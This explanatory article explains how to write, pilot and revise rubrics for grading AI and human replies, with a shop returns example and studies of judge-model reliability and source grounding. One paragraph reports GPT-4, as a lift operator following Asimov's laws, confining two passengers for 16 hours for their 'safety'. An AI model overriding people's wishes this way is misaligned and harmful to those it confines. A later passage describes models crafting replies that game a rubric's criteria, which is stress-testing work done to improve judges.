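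In the experiment, only the prompts with reading instructions warned the models that many rules contain ambiguities, so the warning may account for some of the improvement. The entropy figures also don't measure whether the models agreed on the reading that the rule's authors intended. Still, a reading instruction is only one sentence long, so it is worth trying before rewriting the rule itself. He and colleagues tested such rewrites separately.

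### When a verdict follows from the rubric

Scope clauses settle what each criterion means, but two clear criteria can still favour different answers. Some of the courts' principles deal with such conflicts. One is that a specific provision prevails over a general one, but this doesn't help when a requirement to give a next step conflicts with a word limit, because neither is a special case of the other. Another is that courts should give effect to neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other. If the shop applied this to grounding and helpfulness, it would have to drop both criteria, leaving nothing to grade.

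The rubric for the campus travel question from Pan and colleagues has no rule for criteria that conflict. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, while answer B recommends only one option. Each answer passes two of the four criteria, and the rubric permits any weighting between the two in the table.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
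| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Let w be the weight on each of the first two criteria. The other two then have a weight of 0.5 − w each, and A's lead over B is

2w − 2(0.5 − w) = 4w − 1

A's lead is 0.40 when w is 0.35, zero when w is 0.25, and −0.40 when w is 0.15. The rubric permits all three values, so it doesn't determine a winner. If it required w to be at least 0.26, A would lead by at least 0.04 whatever weighting a rater chose.

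Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. Each criterion counts as 1 if it favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. A's lead is the weighted sum of these values. A wins if its smallest lead under any permitted weighting is above zero, and B wins if A's largest lead is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric supports no winner. If some permitted weightings favour A and others favour B, the verdict is underdetermined rather than tied. When A and B tie on every criterion, the lead is zero under every weighting, so no choice of weights could produce a winner.

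Many rubrics don't assign weights to their criteria. A rater can then assume only that every criterion matters, so an answer wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. With five pass-or-fail criteria, a comparison can come out in 3⁵ = 243 ways. One answer wins in 62 of them, the answers are equal in one, and the criteria conflict in the other 180.

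Conflicts are less common in practice, probably because a good answer tends to be good in several respects. Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people judged two language models on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one of the two models won without any need to weight the criteria. In the other 22%, a rubric without weights can't determine a winner.

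### Judge models that pick a winner anyway

A rater who has to give a verdict will usually give one, even if the rubric doesn't support it. To measure how often judge models do this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of paired answers to simple tasks such as additions and unit conversions. Five criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. A program checks each criterion, so the correct scores are known. The criteria conflict in 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs in the main test.

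In that test, the judges received only a complete decision rule and a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves. Under the rule, they had to return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and could not infer weights or priorities or count a majority. Six openly available models, run without a reasoning step, correctly handled every pair whose criteria did not conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

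The researchers then swapped the labels of the two answers, and many verdicts changed with the order. The worst judge, GLM-4-9B, chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 766 of the conflicts. In 577 cases across the six models, a judge chose the same answer in both orders. That answer was always the one that won on more criteria, although the prompt had explicitly banned choosing by the number of criteria won. When the criteria divided evenly, no judge made a stable choice.

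Models that reason before they answer almost never made this mistake. Three of them were tested on all 243 possible patterns in several formats, and they picked an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts. Two of the three were also among the original six models, and in that test, with reasoning switched off, they picked winners in 10% and 26% of conflicts. The two tests used different settings, but the same models also made far more errors without reasoning when the researchers kept the settings the same.

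Reasoning can't supply a rule that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged 200 of the conflicts from the answers' full text, once in each order. When the prompt gave no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, even though it recognized the conflict in all 176. In 119 of these, it didn't mention the assumption its verdict depended on. When the prompt included the rule, it never picked a winner. The researchers changed the output format at the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

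The rule is also only as reliable as the scores a judge applies it to. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies on which four people had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Despite the explicit rule, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid verdicts. In each of those 16, it had correctly applied the rule to its own scores, which showed no conflict. Human raters' scores also differ from one another, which matters a great deal when people grade helpfulness.

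### Weights, priorities, must-pass criteria and "undecided"

Two replies to the headphones question each fail only one criterion. The curt reply, "Only if they are faulty," fails the third because it gives no next step. The generous reply, "Only if they are faulty. If they are, take them to any branch and we will swap them on the spot," fails the second because the policy doesn't promise a swap. The shop wants raters to say which reply is better.

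The most familiar remedy is to weight the criteria. If all four count equally, the two replies tie at 0.75. If the second criterion has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the curt reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Precise weights settle almost every comparison, but they often suggest more precision than the reasoning behind them supports.

HUMAINE shows that weighting criteria can decide more comparisons, but at the risk of contradicting people's overall preferences. Counting all four criteria equally decided 87.8% of the comparisons, about ten percentage points more than using no weights. Where people had named an overall winner, the verdicts contradicted their choice in 1.9% of cases. This rate was low mainly because most comparisons were easy. It was about 11% for comparisons that only equal weights could decide and 0.9% for those that needed no weights.

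A rubric can also give a range for each weight instead of an exact value. Pan and colleagues let each of the four criteria count for anything from 20% to 40%. If three criteria favour one answer and the fourth favours the other, the three carry at least 60% of the weight, so the answer they favour wins. If two criteria favour one answer, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, each side could carry 40%, so the rule picks no winner. The rule decided only 2.5 percentage points more comparisons than using no weights, but it contradicted people's choices in only 3.9% of those additional comparisons. In another version, safety could count for up to 55%, so an answer favoured by the other three criteria was no longer certain to win if safety favoured the other answer.

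People who struggle to put numbers on their priorities can judge sample pairs instead, and a program can find weights that fit their choices. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters, using up to four conflicting comparisons from each, and found weights that fit 78 of them. The extra verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice in 16 of 106 cases, so a few sample pairs are a weak basis for setting weights.

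Weights always allow strength on some criteria to make up for weakness on another. If the shop used equal weights and passed any reply that scored at least 0.75, the generous reply would pass despite its false promise.

A priority order avoids this. Raters compare the replies on the most important criterion first and move to the next only if the replies tie. If grounding ranks above the next step, the curt reply wins. For four pass-or-fail criteria, weights in the ratio 8:4:2:1 give the same results, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. On a fine scale, a priority order can be too severe, because a lead of one point out of 100 on the first criterion makes the other criteria irrelevant.

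The rubric's author has to state that the order works this way, because merely calling one criterion more important than another resolves far fewer conflicts. In TradeoffBench, Pan and colleagues required correctness to weigh at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the other three criteria. These requirements determined a winner in only 496 of the 1,345 conflicts.

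A priority order also doesn't define its criteria. The novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics rank protecting humans above obeying them. A paper by He and colleagues describes a conversation in which GPT-4 had to follow these laws as the operator of a lift during a deadly epidemic. When two passengers wanted to go to the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It was still holding them there after 16 hours. The model had followed the order correctly, but the laws don't specify whether imprisonment counts as harm.

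Must-pass criteria are simpler. A reply that fails one fails altogether, however good it is otherwise. They suit requirements that nothing can make up for, such as not inventing promises. But each must-pass criterion gives raters another chance to reach different verdicts. If two raters disagree on each of four criteria in 5% of cases, and these disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). One disagreement is enough to change the verdict on an otherwise good reply. Vague requirements such as "friendly" therefore make poor must-pass criteria.

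Must-pass criteria don't always settle comparisons. If grounding and the next step are both required, the curt and generous replies both fail, and a rater still doesn't know which is better.

The last option is to let raters answer "undecided". This is the only accurate verdict when the rubric supports no winner, but raters need to know when to use it. In another part of TradeoffBench, the six models could return "tie" but had no rule for conflicts. They picked a winner in 97% to 100% of the conflicts that Pan and colleagues counted, even though nearly all the models used "tie" correctly whenever two answers were exactly equal. "Equal" and "undecided" should be separate options because only undecided pairs need further work.

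A safer option still is for raters to score only the criteria and for a program to work out the verdict. For a rubric without weights, the program needs only four lines: it returns "equal" if the answers score the same on every criterion, A if some criteria favour A and none favours B, B in the reverse case, and "undecided" otherwise. This prevents verdicts that the scores don't support, but it can't correct a wrong score.

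Someone then has to deal with the undecided pairs, which takes time, but in HUMAINE, at least, that time is well spent. Of the verdicts that equal weights produced, 8% were on pairs that the 20–40% range left undecided, and these included 54% of all the verdicts that contradicted people's choices.

The shop can combine several of these remedies in one scoring rule:

- A reply passes if it meets the first three criteria.
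- Of two replies, the better one is the one that meets both the first and the second criterion. If both replies do, a next step decides, and after that the word limit. If they still match, they are equal.
- If neither reply meets both the first and the second criterion, return "undecided" and send the pair to the shop.

Under this rule, the curt and generous replies both fail, but the curt one is better. A good reply of 51 words can pass, and its length counts against it only when it is compared with an equally good reply that keeps to the limit. The third line applies when, for example, one reply gets the rule about faults wrong and the other invents a free replacement. The shop hasn't decided which of these does its customers more harm, so the raters shouldn't have to guess.

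## Testing a rubric on raters and revising it

The shop's rubric now has four criteria, a pair of graded examples, several scope clauses and a scoring rule, but nobody has graded with it yet. Its author can't find the remaining gaps by rereading it, because an author reads every sentence with the intended meaning already in mind. Other people have to try it out in a pilot, which has five steps:

1. Two or more people who did not write the rubric grade the same sample of answers. They work separately and write a short reason for each verdict.
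2. The author collects every split, meaning every case where the raters gave different verdicts, and uses their reasons to find the cause.
3. The author edits the clause responsible, if there is one, and leaves the rest alone.
4. New raters grade new answers with the edited text.
5. Once they agree often enough for the purpose, the author freezes the text, gives it a version number and records that number with every verdict.

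The sample should include many answers near the pass mark, because raters will agree about obvious passes and failures under almost any wording.

The written reasons matter because a verdict alone can suggest the wrong cause of an error. Before an experiment with judge models, Han and Kim tested two of them on an invented medical reply that consisted only of questions to the user. Both judges passed the reply on a criterion that fails replies asking the user for more information. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail but then recorded the criterion as met. Its error came from the criterion's wording, in which "met" means that something is absent, so a better definition of a question would not have helped. It would probably work better to ask whether the reply requests information and have a program turn "yes" into a fail.

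### One round on the headphones rubric

Suppose two shop employees who didn't help write the rubric grade 40 replies on the three criteria that need judgment, while a program counts the words. They agree on 111 of the 120 verdicts and split on the other nine.

| What the reply contained | Splits | The raters' reasons | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, if they are faulty," without "only" | 3 | One took "if" to mean "only if". The other wanted the limit spelled out. | Ambiguity | Name this reply in the criterion as a pass |
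| "See our website" as the only next step | 3 | One thought it was enough. The other thought it too thin. | Vagueness | Add a boundary pair |
| No next step, for a customer already at the returns desk | 2 | One saw nothing left to advise. The other applied the criterion as written. | Missing scope clause | Add the clause |
| A demand for a receipt | 1 | One rater had overlooked it. | Rater error | Tell the rater and leave the text alone |

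The author could respond to the overlooked receipt by adding "Check for receipts", but every later rater would then have to read an instruction that corrects one person's slip. If several raters had missed the receipt, the author would have reason to suspect the rubric.

The raters' reasons show where the text can be read two ways, but the shop has to choose which reading to use. It accepts "Yes, if they are faulty" because a customer who has just asked about opened headphones will understand the condition. It decides that "See our website" alone isn't enough. Its first draft of a passing example ends "See our website to start a return", but the policy doesn't mention online returns, so that reply would fail the grounding criterion. The shop changes the ending to "See our website for our returns policy."

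### Fresh replies and fresh raters

Having the same two raters regrade the same nine cases is the quickest test of the edits but an unreliable one, because they would almost certainly agree more even if the edits were useless. Two raters who read a criterion identically, but who each make random errors on 5% of replies, will disagree on 9.5% of them. If they regrade only the replies they disagreed on, using the same rubric, they will agree on about 90.5% of those, because few of the errors will recur.

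Retesting a revised rubric on the old replies would make the edits look too good. The same raters may remember their earlier verdicts, and even new raters would agree more on these replies because the author wrote the new clauses to settle them. If the rubric lists "Yes, if they are faulty" as a pass, raters will agree on that reply, but the author needs to know whether the rubric also helps with "Sure, as long as there's a fault."

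Discussion has a similar effect. If two raters talk before they grade, they can settle on a convention that isn't in the rubric, or the less confident one may defer to the other. Their agreement then depends on a conversation that the next raters won't have had. Discussion is useful after both have recorded their verdicts, provided the rubric's author adds what they agree on to the text and tests it on people who weren't there.

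Suppose two more employees grade 40 new replies, and the splits on the next-step criterion fall from five to two. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the edits had done nothing, the seven splits would divide at least this unevenly between the two rounds about 43% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 12.5% to 5%, the shop would need about 220 replies in each round. A smaller check is to collect new replies like those that caused splits, such as 20 that send the customer to a web page, and see whether raters still split on them.

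### The finished rubric

The shop now freezes the text as version 1.0.

*Before grading*

- Grade everything the assistant sends in reply, but not the pages it links to.
- Use only the policy text supplied with the reply, as it stood when the customer asked. If it has two reasonable readings, accept a condition or promise that either reading supports.
- Ignore spelling, tone and missing greetings unless they change the meaning.
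- A fault that no criterion mentions does not affect the verdict. Report it to the rubric's author.
- Answer "cannot assess" only if part of the reply is missing or unreadable, and send that reply to the shop.

*Criteria*

1. The reply states that the customer can return opened headphones only if they are faulty. Any wording with this meaning passes, including "Yes, if they are faulty."
2. The policy supports every condition the reply sets for a return and every promise it makes about one. This criterion protects customers from rules and promises that the shop has not made.
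3. The reply includes at least one step the customer can take next, such as contacting the shop. Judge this as a customer who has seen only this conversation. If the customer is already taking the right step, the reply passes without another.
   - Pass: "Only if they are faulty. If yours are, contact us."
   - Fail: "Only if they are faulty. For anything else, contact us." This sends the customer to the shop about something else.
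   - Pass: "Only if they are faulty. See our website for our returns policy."
   - Fail: "Only if they are faulty. See our website." This doesn't tell the customer what to look for.
4. The reply has at most 50 words. A program counts each stretch of text between spaces, ignoring any without a letter or digit, and includes the greeting and sign-off.

*Scoring, by program*

- A reply passes if it meets criteria 1, 2 and 3.
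- Of two replies, the better one is the one that meets both 1 and 2. If both replies do, criterion 3 decides, and after that criterion 4. If they still match, they are equal.
- If neither reply meets both 1 and 2, return "undecided" and send the pair to the shop.

The change log that goes with the text lists the three edits from the pilot and two known problems: the policy leaves the time limit for faulty headphones unclear, and the word count doesn't work for languages written without spaces. When the shop fixes either problem, it should issue version 1.1 and have raters grade one batch of replies under both versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the assistant or the rubric caused a change in the pass rate.

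### Training raters

Organizations that grade on a large scale usually train their raters first. The raters study the rubric, grade practice answers, see the agreed verdicts and discuss their mistakes. In *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, Weigle (1998) compared eight new and eight experienced raters of English essays before and after training. At first the new raters were stricter and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in strictness remained. Training seems to reduce random error more than it brings raters to a common standard.

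Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the standard directly. Raters score examples of good, average and poor work, then compare their scores with those of experts. In 2012, Roch and colleagues pooled studies of job-performance ratings and found that the training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. Accuracy here means closeness to the experts' scores, so the result shows that raters can learn someone else's standard, but it doesn't show whether they could have learned it from a written rubric alone.

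Trainers also answer questions, and their answers can fill gaps in the rubric without anyone noticing. To measure this effect, an author can train one pair of raters and have another pair only read the rubric. If the trained pair agree on 95% of verdicts and the untrained pair on 80%, much of the agreement probably depends on what the trainer said or showed them. The author can then add the trainer's most useful answers to the rubric.

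### When graders change their standard

Rubric writers often discover what they want only as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. In their study, nine professionals who build products with language models wrote criteria for a simple task and graded the results. In the standard version of the task, a model had to identify up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

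Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of fault, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs failed, they wanted to require this of most items instead. Another participant, who had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

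Both kinds of change altered the standard midway, but relaxing the proper-noun rule is more worrying. The question about "#Nike" exposed a gap that the author had to fill one way or the other. Participants relaxed the proper-noun rule, which had no such gap, because the model kept breaking it. A standard that changes with the model's performance can't be used to compare that model with a better one.

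One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A rater who does this looks reliable, but their grades no longer reflect their judgment. This is another reason to bring in new raters after revising the rubric, since the old ones may defend their earlier grades.

The study is small, and its participants were writing their own criteria, so it doesn't show how far raters drift when they work from a fixed rubric. But it does suggest some precautions. One participant recommended looking at 20 examples before choosing any criteria, and drawing them from several models of different quality would be sensible. After that, the rubric's author should change the standard only between rounds, and regrade earlier answers each time. Mixing a few already graded answers into each later batch will reveal raters who have changed their standard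 without saying so.

A related problem is that judge models are sensitive to wording. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this "rubric execution drift" in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. The judge interprets the rubric differently even though the author's standard hasn't changed.

### Rewriting rules until readings agree

Pilots take time, so researchers have tried to automate the revision. He and colleagues had a language model rewrite five of their 56 rules for AI replies. They chose the five rules on which one judge model's verdicts varied most across the 12 reading instructions from their other experiment.

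The researchers tried two methods of rewriting. In the first, a smaller model received three conversations with split verdicts and proposed ten new wordings per round. A program kept the wording with the lowest entropy, a measure of how evenly the verdicts split. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for wordings that reduced disagreement and stayed close to the original, letter by letter. The researchers then measured entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

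| The reply originally had to | After the rewrite it had to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
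| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The paper is inconsistent about which wording of the torture rule came first. Its discussion of the results gives "not promote" as the original and "discourage and oppose" as the revision. But the full list of rules, the description of the experiment and the figure showing the rewrites all give the duty to oppose as the original, so the discussion almost certainly has the two reversed.

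The revised rule demands less than the original. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. Under the original rule, a literal reader fails the reply because it doesn't oppose torture, while a reader who follows the rule's purpose passes it because torture never came up. Under the revised rule, both readers pass it, because a reply that doesn't mention torture satisfies the prohibition on any reading. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this change probably accounts for much of the fall in entropy.

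The "not promote or condone" rewrite clarifies the rule if its writers only wanted to ban support for cruelty. If they wanted replies to speak out against it, the rewrite weakened the rule. He et al. asked seven people whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, scoring 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for unsure. The "not promote or condone" version averaged 0.43. Another version, which required replies to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" cruel treatment, averaged 1.00 because all seven people answered yes.

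An author can check whether an edit made a criterion easier to pass by comparing pass rates before and after. If nearly every answer passes the new version, raters may agree because the criterion no longer separates good answers from bad ones. It also helps to grade only the answers to which the rule clearly applies. For example, if raters agree more on replies to questions about torture after the edit, the wording is clearer.

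The two rules about humanity need the same check, even though their rewritten versions still ask for something positive. A pancake recipe, for example, doesn't prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks, so a judge could now fail almost every ordinary reply if strict, or pass almost all of them if lenient. Either pattern could produce entropy near zero.

The rewrites based on sample conversations could stray much further from a rule's original meaning. One turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that the reply include an original song or rhyme that promotes good behavior. The reward for staying close to the original text discourages changes like this, but it measures similarity in spelling rather than meaning, and changing a few letters can turn a duty into a prohibition. The same judge model guided the rewriting and supplied the final verdicts, so the low entropy doesn't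 show that other raters would agree.

### Editing the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim changed less text and checked the results against human verdicts. Five judge models graded a fifth of the items in three datasets on each sub-criterion and explained their verdicts. For each quality being graded, a program picked the sub-criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five and never more than half of the sub-criteria. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote each of these once, using the disputed items and the judges' explanations. Where possible, it also received pairs of items to attach as examples, each pairing an item that all five judges had passed with one that all five had failed.

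The judges then graded the remaining items. As a control, the researchers had the same model edit an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. They decided in advance to count a rise in alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement among the judges, only if it was at least 0.05 and statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Dataset | Change in alpha | Change in alpha compared with editing random clauses | Change in agreement with people |
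|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR (chat replies) | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two gains in alpha on SummEval met the standard. They show that disagreement between judges is a useful guide to which clauses need work, because editing other clauses in the same way did almost nothing. But the judges moved no closer to the experts' ratings of the summaries. The change was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement or a somewhat larger decline is also possible.

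On all three datasets, the judges matched people slightly less well after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote random ones as a control, but none of these differences was statistically clear.

The likely reason is that the editor had information showing that the judges read a clause in two ways, but not which reading the experts intended, so it could make all five judges adopt the wrong one. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clause, then using a small set of human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what it should mean. Similarly, in the shop's pilot, the raters exposed the problem with "if" and the shop settled it.

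The lack of a gain on the other two datasets is harder to interpret. On HealthBench the procedure edited only five of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the items, and found no suitable examples for any of them. On USR the judges already agreed fairly well about several qualities. The editor also came from the same company as three of the five judges, so its wording may have suited them better than it would other raters.

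### Dropping, choosing and locking criteria

An author can also discard a disputed criterion instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this with at least three judge models. Each criterion gets a score of

(a + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of answers graded and a is the number on which all the judges agreed. At the strictest setting, a criterion needs a score of 0.80 to stay. If the judges agree on 17 of 20 answers, it scores 18/22, or 0.82, and stays. If they agree on 16, it scores 0.77 and goes.

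Removing the criteria that caused the most trouble raised the judges' kappa with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743 on a set of legal tasks. On one set of financial tasks, only 286 of 624 criteria remained and kappa rose from 0.851 to 0.971, but the reference verdicts came from a language model. Some improvement is expected because the later figures exclude the troublesome criteria, which the judges have not become any better at applying.

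Filtering this way can also remove an important criterion. If judges disagree about whether a reply invents a promise, dropping the grounding criterion would make the shop's rubric more consistent but much less useful. Filtering for unanimity also favors criteria that almost every answer passes or fails, so Chen and colleagues separately select criteria that distinguish well between AI systems. Even after filtering, the legal results showed bias, with the judges giving positive verdicts in 56–63% of cases, compared with 47% for the humans.

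*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) selects criteria based on what people prefer. It starts with pairs of replies for which people have chosen the better one. A language model lists the differences within each pair, and the method merges these into a set of about 20 criteria. This set favors differences that come up often, such as length, even if people prefer the longer reply only about half the time. A further step keeps the criteria on which the preferred reply usually scores higher.

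This selection raised the judges' accuracy in predicting people's choices on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, but alpha among the judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499. Han and Kim's edits, by contrast, had raised agreement among the judges without bringing them closer to people. An author who kept only changes that raised alpha would have rejected this selection. However, the smallest judge did worse with the selected criteria than with no rubric.

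Preferences are also a poor guide to requirements that should override them, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. Many customers would prefer a reply that promises to swap their headphones on the spot. The researchers describe a similar danger with a vague rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. A judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that offers 60 days for a return when the policy allows 30.

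To find such weaknesses, they had one model write replies designed to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model check whether the replies succeeded. Rewriting the criteria cut the share of successful attempts from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. A rubric's author can use the same idea in a pilot by asking someone to write the worst reply that still passes.

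Hong and colleagues focus on keeping the source rubric's application fixed without changing its meaning. Their method, RULERS, has a language model turn the rubric into a checklist with score descriptions and rules for what counts as evidence. A program then stores the result with a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. Every answer gets the same checklist, and anyone can use the hash to confirm which version produced a score. The shop could do the same with version 1.0.

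When Hong and colleagues had the judge reinterpret the original rubric for each answer instead of using the locked checklist, agreement with human scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on four datasets. Locking probably helps, but the standard errors were about as large as these drops, so the experiment doesn't establish by how much. They also warn that a vague rubric can stay vague as a checklist, which is why the shop should lock its text only after the pilot.

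## Grading whether an answer is supported by its sources

The shop's policy is only two sentences long, so raters can remember all of it while they check a reply. Most grounding checks involve longer sources, such as news articles, contracts or search results. The usual criterion is some version of "The source supports every claim in the answer." It contains no word of degree like "helpful", and it doesn't seem to depend on the rater's taste.

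Suppose someone asks when the New York subway opened. A question-answering system answers, "The subway was first opened in late 1904," and cites an encyclopedia passage that gives only the year, 1904. The answer is true, since the subway opened in October 1904, and a lenient rater may accept "late" as harmless. A strict rater fails the answer because the passage doesn't give the time of year. To do so, the strict rater has to treat "late" as a separate claim, reject a near match and ignore anything they know about the subway's history. The criterion doesn't specify whether raters should do any of these things.

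### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, use the subway answer to train raters, and they fail it. Their paper was an early attempt to settle such decisions with a definition. A statement is "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS, if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides the parts of a source that it relies on.
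2. A reader can tell what the statement means, given the earlier conversation and the time.
3. A version of the statement that makes sense without the conversation is a declarative sentence, so questions and commands don't qualify.
4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to the source," followed by that version.

When a claim depends on its context, raters check a rewritten version that makes its meaning explicit. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." Raters can't check that sentence alone, so they check "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." They may use the conversation to work out this version, but not the source, because a source can make a garbled answer seem clear. Rashkin and colleagues found that raters judged clarity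 strictly only when they couldn't yet see the source.

The time matters because some claims become true or false as time passes. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2015 and true in 2021, although the source gave the same date of death.

The researchers trained nine paid annotators in Hyderabad, India, and had five of them judge each answer. The table shows how well they agreed on whether the source supported an answer. To get expert verdicts for comparison, two of the researchers also judged 50 answers from each of two datasets and settled their differences by discussion.

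| What the annotators judged | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Alpha among annotators | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Answers to a series of questions | 89% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics | 88% | 0.79 | – |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | – |

These are good results for a hard task, but some of the agreement may have come from training rather than the definition. The annotators had been through a pilot with written reasons, feedback on their mistakes and rulings on difficult cases. They were also more lenient than the experts. For example, they passed an answer that named the singer John Mayer, which the experts did not pass because the source mostly called him just "Mayer". Yet when a source called the politician Ann Veneman only "she" and "Veneman", three of five annotators failed the answer. Rashkin and colleagues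 later found that their instructions had to set a standard for names, including whether a surname is enough to identify someone.

### Dividing an answer into claims

Before checking every claim, a rater has to decide what counts as one claim. The encyclopedia passage also mentions that the subway runs 24 hours a day. Suppose the system had written, "The New York subway, which runs all night, opened in late 1904." Three raters who read the sentence and the source the same way could still give different scores. A rater who treats the sentence as one claim finds that the source supports 0% of it. A rater who counts two claims, one about service and one about the opening, gets 50%. A rater who also separates "opened in 1904" from "late in the year" gets 67%.

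An all-or-nothing verdict avoids this problem, because the sentence fails however it is divided. Rashkin and colleagues use one, as does *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But an answer with one imprecise date then gets the same failing grade as a wholly invented one. As with must-pass criteria, each extra claim also gives raters another chance to disagree. If two raters disagree on 2% of claims, and these disagreements are independent, they will disagree on at least one claim in about a third of answers with 20 claims.

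Splitting a sentence can also hide an error. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a golf report. Players hit five holes-in-one in a single day, equalling a record from 2002, and Camilo Villegas hit two of them. A model's summary describes Villegas as "scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". A rater who splits this into "Villegas scored two holes-in-one" and "The day's play tied a record" will find support for both, but the summary wrongly attributes the record to Villegas. Raters should therefore check the whole sentence after checking its parts. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge entire summaries because statements that are each supported can together give an unsupported account.

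Protocols conflict on which sentences need support from a source. Jacovi and colleagues tested judge-model instructions that exempt greetings, questions, disclaimers and opinions. In the training material from Rashkin and colleagues, however, an answer that calls Louis XIV "a very good person" fails because the source doesn't contain that opinion.

### Background knowledge and the green jacket

Few people want raters to accept only what a source states word for word. The passage about Harrison gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. A rater has to subtract to find that he was 25 when the album came out, and Rashkin and colleagues accept this. They treat another calculation as harder to judge, in which a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and an answer gives 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy.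 The total is right, but the rater must also know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues consider some use of personal knowledge unavoidable and let users of their definition decide how much to allow.

Ding and colleagues give an example of how raters can disagree without such a decision. According to another passage in the golf report, in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and in 1986 he received his sixth. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Two raters can each apply the criterion correctly to what they know and still disagree about this summary, because a rater who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will pass it and one who doesn't will fail it.

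To deal with such cases, Ding and colleagues added two categories to the usual ones and labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries.

| Category | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of each event, relation and state in it. | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence but doesn't spell out every part. | 13% |
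| Out-dependent | The document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge. | 9% |
| Ambiguous | The sentence or document has several readings that lead to different categories. | Under 1% |
| Fabricated | Neither the document nor outside knowledge supports the sentence, and the document doesn't contradict it. | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false. | About 3% |

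The Masters sentence is out-dependent. The golf fan and the novice can now agree on this label because it depends on whether the document alone is enough, rather than on what each of them knows. Annotators also had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact, in this case Wikipedia's article on the Augusta National Golf Club.

Outside knowledge caused difficulty far more often than ambiguity did. One of the few ambiguous sentences says that a chemical plant moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. A rubric writer with limited time should therefore decide how raters may use outside knowledge before looking for ambiguities.

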